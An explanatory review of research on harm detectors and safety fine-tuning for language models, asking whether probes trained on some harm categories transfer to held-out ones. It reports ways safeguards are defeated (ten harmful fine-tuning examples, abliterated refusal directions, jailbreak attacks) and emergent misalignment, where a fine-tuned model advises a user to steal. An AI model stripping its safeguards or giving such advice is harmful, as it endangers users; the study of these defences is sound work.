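# Do harm detectors and safety training carry over to kinds of harm they were not trained on?

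## Harm detectors, safety fine-tunes and the held-out category test

To keep large language models from helping with harmful projects, companies that deploy them train detectors to flag harmful requests and answers, and train the models themselves to decline. Both kinds of training need labelled examples, and the labels usually cover only some categories of harm, such as hate speech, self-harm or weapons. To find out whether the training carries over to other categories, researchers leave one out of the training data and use it only for testing. They call this the held-out category.

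Suppose a team has labels for hate speech and fraud but none for cyberattacks, and its detector does well on new examples of both labelled categories. Then users begin asking the model for help breaking into networks. The team can rely on its existing detector, or it can first collect cyberattack labels, which takes time and money. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for cyber misuse alone on more than a million labelled passages. They also describe a general rise in cyberattacks in October 2026, so a team may need a detector well before it has the labels to train one. The team also can't assume that its existing detector will work on cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on cyber-misuse detectors for Google's models, lists robustness to shifts in the data as a problem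 that is still difficult.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are called the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a request of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers. Anyone who builds a detector on activations has to choose which of these vectors to use.

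Detectors often read a late layer at the last token of the user's message, because by then the model has processed the whole request. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used the final layer at that position, then tried the end of the formatted prompt, four tokens later, after the markers that open the model's turn. It tested both positions on two datasets the detector had not seen in training. Moving to the later position raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions meant to hijack an assistant. A detector may therefore do poorly on new material because of the token position it reads.

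Alfano and colleagues score every token instead, so their detector can raise an alert partway through an answer, in time to stop the rest.

### Probes, classifiers and safety fine-tunes

The cheapest thing to train is a linear probe, a small classifier that scores activations by projecting them on one direction. In its logistic form it computes

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

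Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fits a separate probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, using ten harmful prompts for each. With thousands of weights and so few prompts, a probe can separate its training examples by chance, so it should be judged only by its scores on new text.

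A still simpler probe needs no fitting at all. Average the activations over the harmful texts, average them over the harmless texts, and subtract:

d = mean(x over harmful texts) − mean(x over harmless texts).

This d is the mean-difference direction, and the score of a new text is d · x. Maruyama and Pace computed one such direction for each of seven harm categories in the open model Olmo 3 7B, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category and an equal number of harmless ones. The direction d also includes any other average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as sentence form or vocabulary. Logistic weights can pick up the same cues.

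The team's probe scores requests with a dot product, so it would give cyberattack requests high scores, and thus transfer to them, only if they push the activations along the direction that the team found from hate speech and fraud. A push at a right angle to that direction, however large, doesn't change the score.

Practical probes are often a little more elaborate. Alfano and colleagues built one that feeds the activations through a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the conversation, before the logistic step. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters, while the model it is applied to has 501 billion parameters.

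A fine-tuned classifier is a language model whose weights have been trained further to output a verdict on a text. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are well-known examples. Such a classifier needs only the text, not the deployed model's activations, but it requires running a second model. A probe can only weigh features that the deployed model already computes, while fine-tuning can create new ones, including features that fit only the training categories.

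Detectors leave the deployed model as it is. A safety fine-tune changes how that model responds to harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out the standard objective for fine-tuning on example answers. Given system prompts s_i, user messages u_i and target answers a_i, training looks for the change Δθ to the model's weights θ that minimises

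Σ_i −log p(a_i | s_i, u_i; θ + Δθ).

Training with this formula makes the target answers as likely as possible. If the targets are refusals of harmful requests, the result is a safety fine-tune. Qi and colleagues instead fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples, and ten were enough to remove its safeguards. The formula contains no term for harm in general. Training on refusals of hate speech makes those refusals more likely, but the effect on responses to malware requests depends on which weights changed. Developers therefore test a safety fine-tune by sending the model harmful requests and measuring how often, or how usefully, it complies. Refusals are an indirect sign of how the model represents harm, because the direction that tracks harmfulness can differ from the one that tracks refusal.

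### Where harm categories come from

Harm categories such as "cyberattacks" and "fraud" come from lists drawn up by research groups, standards bodies and company lawyers, and the lists differ. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts questions and answers into 14 categories adapted from earlier research. Qi and colleagues took the 11 categories of their benchmark, HEx-PHI, from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark with 12 hazards, which a working group of the nonprofit MLCommons chose by consensus.

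| Kind of request | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and malware | Financial crime, property crime, theft | Malware | Nonviolent crimes |
| Fraud | Financial crime, property crime, theft | Fraud/deception | Nonviolent crimes |
| Weapons | Drug abuse, weapons, banned substance | Physical harm | Indiscriminate weapons; illegal firearms under nonviolent crimes |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | Physical harm | Suicide and self-harm |

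BeaverTails has no cyber category, and its annotator guide lists hacking under financial crime, next to money laundering and pyramid schemes. If the team's fraud labels come from BeaverTails, its training data may already include some hacking examples, so a good score on "unseen" hacking requests would be weak evidence that training carries over to new kinds of harm. AILuminate puts both fraud and hacking under nonviolent crimes, so holding out that category removes both from the training data. Only HEx-PHI has separate categories for fraud and hacking.

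Some requests fall into two categories under any list of harms. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give the example of a request to write malware that steals personal data, which is both a malware request and a privacy violation. When they worked from malware examples and tested on privacy violation, they first removed such requests so that the held-out category would not leak into the malware examples. Categories also overlap in BeaverTails, where the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.41.

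The lists also label different things. HEx-PHI is a set of instructions that are each harmful on their own. BeaverTails labels a question and its answer together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety judgements to new policies, gives this mismatch, along with the differences between category lists, as a reason why the same item changes from safe to unsafe under a different scheme. A detector can therefore lose accuracy on a new dataset because the dataset defines harm differently, even if the detector handles the subject well.

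### Weak labels and the performance gap

The labels a team has may be wrong. Weak labels are training labels from an imperfect source, such as a smaller model, a keyword rule or a hurried annotator. Even careful human annotators disagree. Those who labelled BeaverTails agreed on safe versus unsafe 81.68% of the time. Keyword rules make cruder mistakes. Qi and colleagues tested one that treated words such as "illegal" as signs of refusal. It failed to flag an answer with step-by-step instructions for knocking a website offline, because the answer ended by saying that such attacks are illegal and unethical.

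A strong model trained on weak labels might copy the mistakes. It might also do better than its teacher, because it already has a good internal representation of the task and the labels only need to point to it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the second outcome its name and a way to measure it. They train a small model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples, errors included. They then fine-tune a larger model on those weak labels. Last, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

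PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

It is 0 if the large model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) used the small version of GPT-2 to teach the medium version to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. The teacher scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.025 / 0.138, or about 0.18. When they combined several weak teachers by vote, the student improved to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.174 because the teachers' combined score had also risen, to 0.731. A developer therefore cannot judge the final detector from the PGR alone, and the three scores used to calculate it should always be reported with it.

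Weak labels and missing categories are separate problems. The teacher and student in this experiment worked on the same task, so a high PGR would not show how well the student does on a kind of harm that neither had labels for.

### Ranking well and setting a threshold

The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

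A deployed detector needs a threshold, a score above which it raises an alert, as well as a good ranking. Suppose a team set its threshold at 0.5 using hate speech and fraud. On cyber requests, the detector gives three harmless texts scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and three harmful ones 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60. Every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is 1, but the detector catches only one of the three harmful texts. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch all three without any false alarms, but without labelled cyber examples, the team has no direct way to know that.

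Recall is the share of harmful examples that a detector catches. It means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples that the detector flags by mistake. Fomin tested a detector from the company Deepset that caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Developers therefore often fix the false-positive rate first and then report recall. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. Their probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a language model that checked the text. Even a 5% false-positive rate would produce 50,000 false alarms a day for a service with a million harmless conversations a day.

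Setting a threshold in this way requires only harmless examples, but they need to include legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. Much legitimate security work resembles an attack. A penetration tester, for example, scans networks and probes for weak passwords just as an intruder does. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on cooking questions and essay help may give far more on questions from system administrators.

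Published numbers can make it hard to tell whether a probe ranks harmful requests badly or ranks them well but scores them all a little too low. In Fomin's experiments, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.912 on all held-out datasets pooled together. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench requests. HarmBench contains no harmless examples, so we cannot tell from that figure which failure occurred.

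### Leaving out a category or a dataset

The simplest way to test a detector is to split one pool of examples at random into training and test sets, but this makes the detector look better than it is. Six of the datasets that Fomin collected contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can classify every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. With random splits, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.996.

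A leave-one-dataset-out test trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out. The test texts therefore have different authors and formats, and often a different mix of harms. The 0.912 comes from this test. But the training data may still include the category of harm being tested. For example, with HarmBench left out, the probe could still learn about direct harmful requests from AdvBench, a similar collection.

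In a leave-one-category-out test, a model is trained on all harm categories but one and tested on the one left out. If all the categories come from a single collection such as BeaverTails, the source and labelling rules stay the same and mainly the subject changes. If each category comes from its own dataset, leaving out a category also leaves out a dataset, so it is impossible to tell whether a drop in the score is due to the new harm or the new wording.

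Fomin ran both tests on the same probe. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when one dataset at a time was held out and 44.6% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both held out. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, the difference was one point (70.8% against 69.8%). Fomin attributes the large drop to the closeness of AdvBench and HarmBench in activation space, so that when only one was held out, the probe still trained on similar data from the other. But the categories in this experiment were types of attack, which are broader than hate speech or cyberattacks, so the team cannot tell from this result how well training on fraud labels carries over to other harms.

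The team can run a version of the test itself by training on fraud and testing on hate speech, then swapping them, but the results will only apply to cyberattacks if those behave like one of the two. A better plan is to find a small cyber test set, since testing takes far fewer labels than training. HEx-PHI has 30 malware requests. With 30 examples, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, which is precise enough to identify a detector that fails outright but not to confirm that a detector is good.

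How much the team should expect from such a test depends on how models represent harm, and researchers hold three views on this. The first is that a model has a single harm axis, a direction that separates harmful from harmless text in every category, so labels for a few categories are enough to find it. The second is that each category has its own subspace, a set of directions that carries the signal for that harm only, so each category needs its own labels. The third is that categories share a common core but also have parts of their own, so a detector trained on some categories will catch some of the harm in the others.

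## The case for one shared harm direction

If a language model computes one general harm signal, which rises for a racist joke, a fake invoice and a piece of malware alike, a team with labels for hate speech and fraud would not need labels for cyberattacks to detect them. There are good reasons to expect models to work this way. They learn from text in which people condemn, prosecute and warn against very different acts in similar terms, so one feature for wrongdoing helps to predict all of it. Safety training then rewards refusing harmful requests of every kind, and using a single signal to trigger refusals is a simple way for a model to do this. Other broad concepts, such as sentiment and truth, also seem to correspond to directions in activation space.

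### What the view predicts for a held-out category

Take the mean-difference direction d_c for each category c, computed against harmless texts on the same subject. In its strongest form, the view is that

d_c = a_c · u, with a_c > 0.

Here u is a direction of length 1 that is the same for every category, and a_c is the strength of the signal in category c. A probe trained on hate speech and fraud would learn the same u as a probe trained on cyberattacks, so the two should rank cyberattack requests equally well. Cyberattack labels should be useful only for setting the threshold.

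The shared-direction view doesn't require a high score on cyberattacks. If harmful and harmless scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation s, AUROC is Φ(a_c / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A signal of three standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.98, and a signal of one gives 0.76. A fraud probe with an AUROC of 0.76 on cyberattacks would still fit the view, as long as a probe trained on cyberattack labels did no better.

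The view also predicts that once researchers delete u from the activations, no linear probe should be able to tell harmful from harmless text in any category.

### The 55 probes and their effective rank

The 55 subcategory probes described earlier come from Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. The subcategories cover narrow harms such as employment scams, data theft and racial hate. Each probe had its own ten harmful prompts, but all 55 used the same ten harmless ones, from a collection of everyday instructions called Alpaca. The probes read the output of each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, at every token of the prompt.

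On test data from the same source, the probes had a mean accuracy of 0.90 and a mean AUROC of about 0.97, with little difference between subcategories. Each probe had only 20 prompts in all, and a tenth of the data was used for testing, so these figures come from many tokens but very few prompts. If the data was split by token, the probes also trained on other tokens from the test prompts, which would make the test easier.

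To see whether the probes point the same way, Shah and colleagues put the 55 weight vectors for a layer into one matrix and took its singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length across all the vectors, then the best direction at a right angle to it, and so on. The squared singular values σ₁², σ₂², … give the amount that each direction accounts for. The effective rank K is the smallest number of directions that together reach a chosen share τ of the total, which the paper calls the energy:

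K = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) ≥ τ }.

For two probes of equal length, the first direction's share of the energy is (1 + c) / 2, where c is the cosine of the angle between the probes. If the hate speech and fraud probes were at right angles, c would be 0, each direction would account for half the energy, and K at τ = 0.95 would be 2. If they were 20 degrees apart, the first direction would account for 97% and K would be 1.

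Shah and colleagues found K = 1 at τ = 0.95 in every layer except the second-to-last. This is a strong result because it requires the vectors to be closely aligned. If 55 vectors have equal lengths and the same cosine c between every pair, the first direction's share is (1 + 54c) / 55, which reaches 0.95 only when c is about 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. By contrast, two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. The result for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct was similar, although the rank fell to one only at lower values of τ.

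The differences that remained between the probes did not follow subject matter either. Shah and colleagues clustered the probes' weight vectors by similarity and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader groups of subcategories. The match, measured by the adjusted Rand index (1 for identical groupings, about 0 for chance), averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. If each kind of harm had its own directions, probes for related scams should have been similar. With ten prompts per probe, though, noise could easily hide such a pattern.

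The probes are similar, but they may be detecting something other than harm. They share the same harmless prompts, which by itself makes their directions more alike. Shah and colleagues also listed the words that each probe scored highest in 300 snippets of text. The lists for the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 have nine of their ten words in common. The shared words include "security", but also "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". Most of the list would suit a probe for news reports just as well as a probe for harm.

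### New probes, new data and steering

Shah and colleagues then tried to delete the harm direction. For each subcategory, they removed the part of every activation vector that lay along the probe's weight vector w:

x′ = x − ((x · w) / (w · w)) w.

They trained new probes on what was left after removing w. If w were the only direction that carried the signal, these probes should have done little better than guessing, but their mean accuracy was about 0.87 and their mean AUROC about 0.96. The new directions also resembled one another, since their effective rank fell to one in every layer by τ = 0.84. Some of this may be estimation error. If w misses the true direction by 30 degrees, removing w leaves half of the true direction's length. If estimation error doesn't explain the result, Llama has at least two harm directions per layer. That would be evidence against a single direction but much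 weaker evidence against a shared one, because a team could still find both from a few categories.

The probes did much worse on data from other sources. Shah and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. They combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score, so one high score was enough to flag a prompt. Mean accuracy was 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. Most of the errors were harmful requests that the probes passed as safe, especially in the earliest and latest layers, and the probes missed even more on Qwen. Taking the highest score can only make a flag more likely, so this rule can't explain the misses, which happened only when none of the 55 probes flagged the request.

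This fall from 0.90 to 0.65 is weak evidence about held-out categories. Many HarmBench requests concern subjects that the probes had trained on, such as malware and weapons, so the main change was in the source and wording of the prompts. The fall shows that 55 probes can have almost the same direction even though that direction works badly on another dataset. Shah and colleagues had a probe for every subcategory and could have scored each one on the other 54. They don't report that test, which would matter most to the team.

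They did test whether the dominant direction affects what the model writes. Call this direction v. They pushed the activations away from v while keeping their length the same:

x′ = |x| (x − αv) / |x − αv|,

where α sets the size of the push. On 100 harmful requests, Llama's share of safe responses rose from 0.89 to 1.00 at the best setting, with a small loss of general knowledge. Against automatically optimised attacks, the push cut the success rate from 0.94 to 0.50 in Llama but left it at 1.0 in Qwen. Merely deleting v raised the share of safe responses only from 0.89 to 0.91. So a strong push along v can make Llama safer, but Llama doesn't need v to produce harmful text. Shah and colleagues also give no result for an equally large push in a random direction, which would show how much of the effect is due to v in particular.

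### One direction from 200 prompts in 12 models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides better evidence for a single direction. The study covers 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each family appears in three versions: base, instruction-tuned, and "abliterated", which means hobbyists have edited the weights to remove the refusal direction.

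For each model, Llorente-Saguer computed one mean-difference direction from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca ones, using activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. To reduce each prompt to one vector, Llorente-Saguer took the largest value that each dimension reached at any token. Llorente-Saguer also stripped the final punctuation from every prompt, because AdvBench requests end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, so a detector could otherwise separate the two almost perfectly by punctuation alone.

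The test data included new AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and three collections that were not used in fitting. Two of these, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, contain harmful requests, and the third, XSTest, supplied 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. The mean-difference direction had an average AUROC of 0.975 across the 12 models, and a direction optimised for ranking reached 0.982. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the two directions caught 70.6% and 79.7% of harmful ones respectively, so directions with nearly equal AUROCs can differ noticeably in use.

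Two further findings suggest that the direction tracks harm in general. The abliterated models' AUROC was within 0.003 of the instruction-tuned models', so the direction does not depend on the model being about to refuse. Deleting the direction also did far more damage than in Shah and colleagues' experiment. When Llorente-Saguer removed it from the four instruction-tuned models and fitted a new one from scratch, the average AUROC was only 0.598, and the two Qwen models were close to chance, at 0.516 and 0.540.

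But the direction depends on where one reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer also computed it from the last token of the formatted prompt, where earlier researchers had found the refusal direction. In the same layer of the same models, the two directions were 73 degrees apart. That is closer than two random directions would be in a space this large, but the cosine is only 0.29, so they have little in common. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well on activations read the other way, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. It is more accurate to say that each way of reading the activations has its own harm direction than that the model has one.

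The study also doesn't hold out a category of harm. Llorente-Saguer gives the main results by dataset, and AdvBench mixes many kinds of harm, including malware. A direction fitted on AdvBench has already been trained on cyberattack requests, so its success on HarmBench shows that it carries over to new collections of broadly similar requests. The team has examples of only hate speech and fraud, and it can't tell from the 0.975 how much worse a direction fitted on those two would do.

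### Weights that produce harmful text

Orgad and colleagues did separate the categories, but they studied how models produce harmful text rather than how they detect it. They first presented the work under the title *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. They used pruning, setting chosen weights to zero to see what the model could no longer do.

They began with 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, along with answers from a copy of the model that no longer refused. For a request and its answer, the loss is L = −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the answer likely. Every weight W then gets a score:

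I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W.

Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.2 with a derivative of −0.5 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. Weights with strongly negative scores help produce harmful answers, while those with positive scores make such answers less likely. Orgad and colleagues averaged each weight's scores over all 412 examples and selected the weights with the most negative averages.

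Some of those weights also matter for ordinary tasks. To find them, Orgad and colleagues computed scores on 412 harmless Alpaca examples, this time ignoring the sign, and took every weight with a large score off the list. They set the weights still on the list to zero, which was about 0.0005% of the model's weights, or some 40,000 in a model with 8 billion.

Orgad and colleagues then asked the pruned models for harmful content, using attacks that stop a model from refusing. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to the person asking. Under the strongest combination of attacks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.79 before pruning. Pruning cut this score by 82% while lowering the model's result on a trivia test by at most five percentage points, and by 97% while lowering it by at most ten. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had practically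 no effect. The method does not work equally well on every ability. When they used it to try to remove factual knowledge, the models also became less able to produce harmful text.

### Pruning one category and testing another

To test whether different harms share this mechanism, Orgad and colleagues pruned with examples from one category and tested on another. They first removed requests that belonged to both. A language model labelled every AdvBench request with all the categories that applied, and the researchers checked by hand that no overlap was left. They also cleaned the test set, HEx-PHI, by hand. They tested a pair of categories only if at least 50 examples remained for pruning, because smaller sets tended to damage the model in general.

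The full matrix covers malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech in three models. Pruning with any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. Orgad and colleagues also measured how much the pruned weights overlapped, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. In all three models, harm categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with trivia questions. Of the three studies, this one separates the categories most carefully, and it shows that the models produce malware and hate speech partly with the same weights.

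It is less clear that those weights are specific to harm. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters still answered most of them, but began with an apology 73% of the time, which it had never done before pruning. Safety training teaches models to refuse some financial questions, such as requests for insider trading tips, and the pruned weights seem to affect related harmless questions too. The common factor among the categories could therefore be that developers trained the model to refuse them. If so, a kind of harm that developers neglected in safety training might not share the mechanism.

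The mechanism behind harmful answers is also spread widely through the model. For refusals, pruning the relevant weights in five to seven consecutive layers had as much effect as pruning them in every layer. For harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues had to prune half of the layers in Llama, and in the two Qwen models no block of up to half the layers was enough. A linear probe uses a direction in the activations of a single layer, so even a fully shared set of weights need not correspond to a single such direction.

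### The effect of alignment training

Safety training seems to create much of this structure. Orgad and colleagues compared published checkpoints from successive stages of Olmo 3 7B's training. For each checkpoint, they looked for the largest reduction in harmful answers they could achieve while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Cut in harmful answers, milder attack | Cut in harmful answers, stronger attack |
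|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 37.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The stronger attack also disables the weights responsible for refusals. After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, so this attack removed most of the benefit. Pruning removed much of the underlying ability only after the model had also trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Each training stage builds on the one before, so the improvement may be due to more training rather than to the use of pairs in particular.

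Other models mostly fit the pattern. Under the milder attack, the cut was 47.5% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 92.2% for the instruction-tuned version. Under the stronger attack, it was only 12.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. The exceptions are the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the cut was 93.5% and 93.4% even for the base versions. Before any pruning, these base versions refused or added warnings in 48% and 40% of their answers, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that their pretraining data contained examples of refusals. Size also mattered, since they could not separate harmful answers from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but could separate them well in models with 14 and 32 billion.

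These percentages measure how cleanly harmful text separates from everything else the model does, not how much malware and hate speech have in common. Five independent mechanisms, one for each category, could all become easier to remove during training. To show that safety training makes the categories share one mechanism, Orgad and colleagues would have to repeat the category matrix at each checkpoint.

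### Emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice may advise a user who complains about their marriage to steal from their husband. A single mechanism for harm would explain this, because training that strengthens the mechanism in one area would strengthen it everywhere.

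They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of reckless sports. They had the fine-tuned model answer 1,000 more prompts from the same area and used those answers to find the weights responsible. Then they pruned those weights from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned model still learned to give bad medical advice, but it gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects. In most cases, pruning with data from one of the other two areas worked about as well.

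Bad advice on medicine, money and sport seems to depend on shared weights, but these are largely not the weights that produce malware and hate speech. Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights they had found with AdvBench, then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. Emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less than when they pruned the bad-advice weights. If a model had one general mechanism for harm, pruning either set should have worked. The results suggest at least two mechanisms, one for carrying out harmful requests and one for giving harmful answers to innocent questions, and the revised version of the paper no longer has "unified" in its title.

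### Producing harm and recognising it

The team needs a detector, so it needs to know whether recognition is shared between categories. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruned models could still recognise harmful requests by asking them for a yes or no. Llama classified 99% of harmful requests as harmful before pruning and 100% afterwards, but its false alarms on harmless versions of the same requests rose from 2% to 32%. Qwen2.5-14B went from 99% to 90% correct on harmful requests and from 100% to 88% on harmless ones. Pruning therefore damaged recognition somewhat, but far less than it damaged the production of harmful text. The researchers had to begin the models' answers for them, because the pruned Qwen otherwise declined to answer 91% of the time.

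Orgad and colleagues found the same pattern in the weights, with separate sets of weights for producing harmful text, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it. The overlap between any two sets (Jaccard index) was below 0.033. A model can therefore use the same weights to write malware and hate speech but recognise them in separate ways, or the reverse, and the cross-category matrix does not rule out either possibility.

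Even recognition may not be a single ability. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the detection weights in Qwen2.5-14B, the model no longer called any harmful request harmful, yet it still refused 81% of them. Some signal of harm evidently survived, and a probe might read it from the activations even though the model said the requests were harmless. In Llama, they could not remove detection without also ruining the model's trivia answers and coherent writing, which suggests that recognising harm there relies on general language skills. They looked for the detection weights using all the AdvBench categories together, so they have no category-by-category results to show whether a model that can no longer flag malware also stops flagging hate speech.

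## The case for category-specific directions

Ransomware is harmful because of what it does to someone else's computer, while racist jokes are harmful because they express contempt for a group of people. Sharing a home address can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whose it is and who wants it. A language model has to distinguish such cases to predict what people write next, so its activations may well represent each kind of harm differently.

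### A strong form and a moderate form

Take again the mean-difference direction d_c for each category c, computed against harmless texts on the same subject. In the strong form of the view, each category has its own subspace at a right angle to all the others, so for any two categories c and k

d_c · d_k = 0.

The team's fraud probe would then fail on cyberattacks. The average gap between its scores for harmful and harmless cyberattack texts is d_fraud · d_cyber, which is 0, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. Adding labels for hate speech, or for ten more categories, would not help, so the team would have to collect cyberattack labels.

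The moderate form adds a shared core:

d_c = a_c · u + r_c.

Here u is the shared direction, a_c is the strength of the shared signal in category c, and r_c is the category's own part, at a right angle to u. If every r_c is zero, we are back to the single-direction view. The fraud probe's score gap on cyberattacks becomes

d_fraud · d_cyber = a_fraud · a_cyber + r_fraud · r_cyber.

If the two category parts are unrelated, the second term is 0, but the first term still lets the probe rank cyberattack requests better than chance. The probe should do worse than one trained on cyberattack labels, which could also use r_cyber. Transfer should be better between related categories, because their category parts overlap.

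On the moderate view, labels from more categories should also help. Averaging the directions of n categories keeps the part they share. If the category-specific parts are equally long and at right angles to each other, their average is 1/√n as long as each one, so it would be half as long with four categories and a quarter as long with sixteen. The team could therefore improve its cyberattack detector without any cyberattack labels, by adding labels for self-harm, weapons and privacy to its training data.

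However, a category part may have nothing to do with harm. If the harmful prompts ask for malware and the harmless ones ask for recipes, r_malware will include a direction for computing in general, which doesn't help distinguish requests to attack a computer from requests to repair one. So two mean-difference directions can be far apart simply because their topics differ.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

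Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, though researchers often use a model's refusal direction to measure harm. They noticed that a chat model may stop refusing a harmful request after the removal of the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the user's message. This suggested that refusal forms at those added tokens, so they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. Their models included chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

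Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so most prompts can't be used to separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They formed one cluster from harmful prompts that the model refused and another from harmless prompts that it answered, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to. At the last instruction token, the exceptions were closer to the cluster with the same harmfulness, while at the last prompt token they were closer to the cluster that got the same response.

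The difference between the two cluster averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. But adding either one to the activations of a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, so counting refusals can't show that the two directions have different effects.

Zhao and colleagues solved this with a reply-inversion test. They put the instruction inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it as "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No".

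The first of these changes is the most convincing, because a direction that only triggered refusals would not make the model answer "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" is the correct answer about the cake, but models also say it when they refuse. Adding the refusal direction to the bomb question also produced "No", so that answer may not reflect any judgement of harm.

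The last instruction token is also an imperfect place to measure harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of that token explained the scores along the harm direction in 71 of 75 runs.

### Would a refusal probe transfer more widely?

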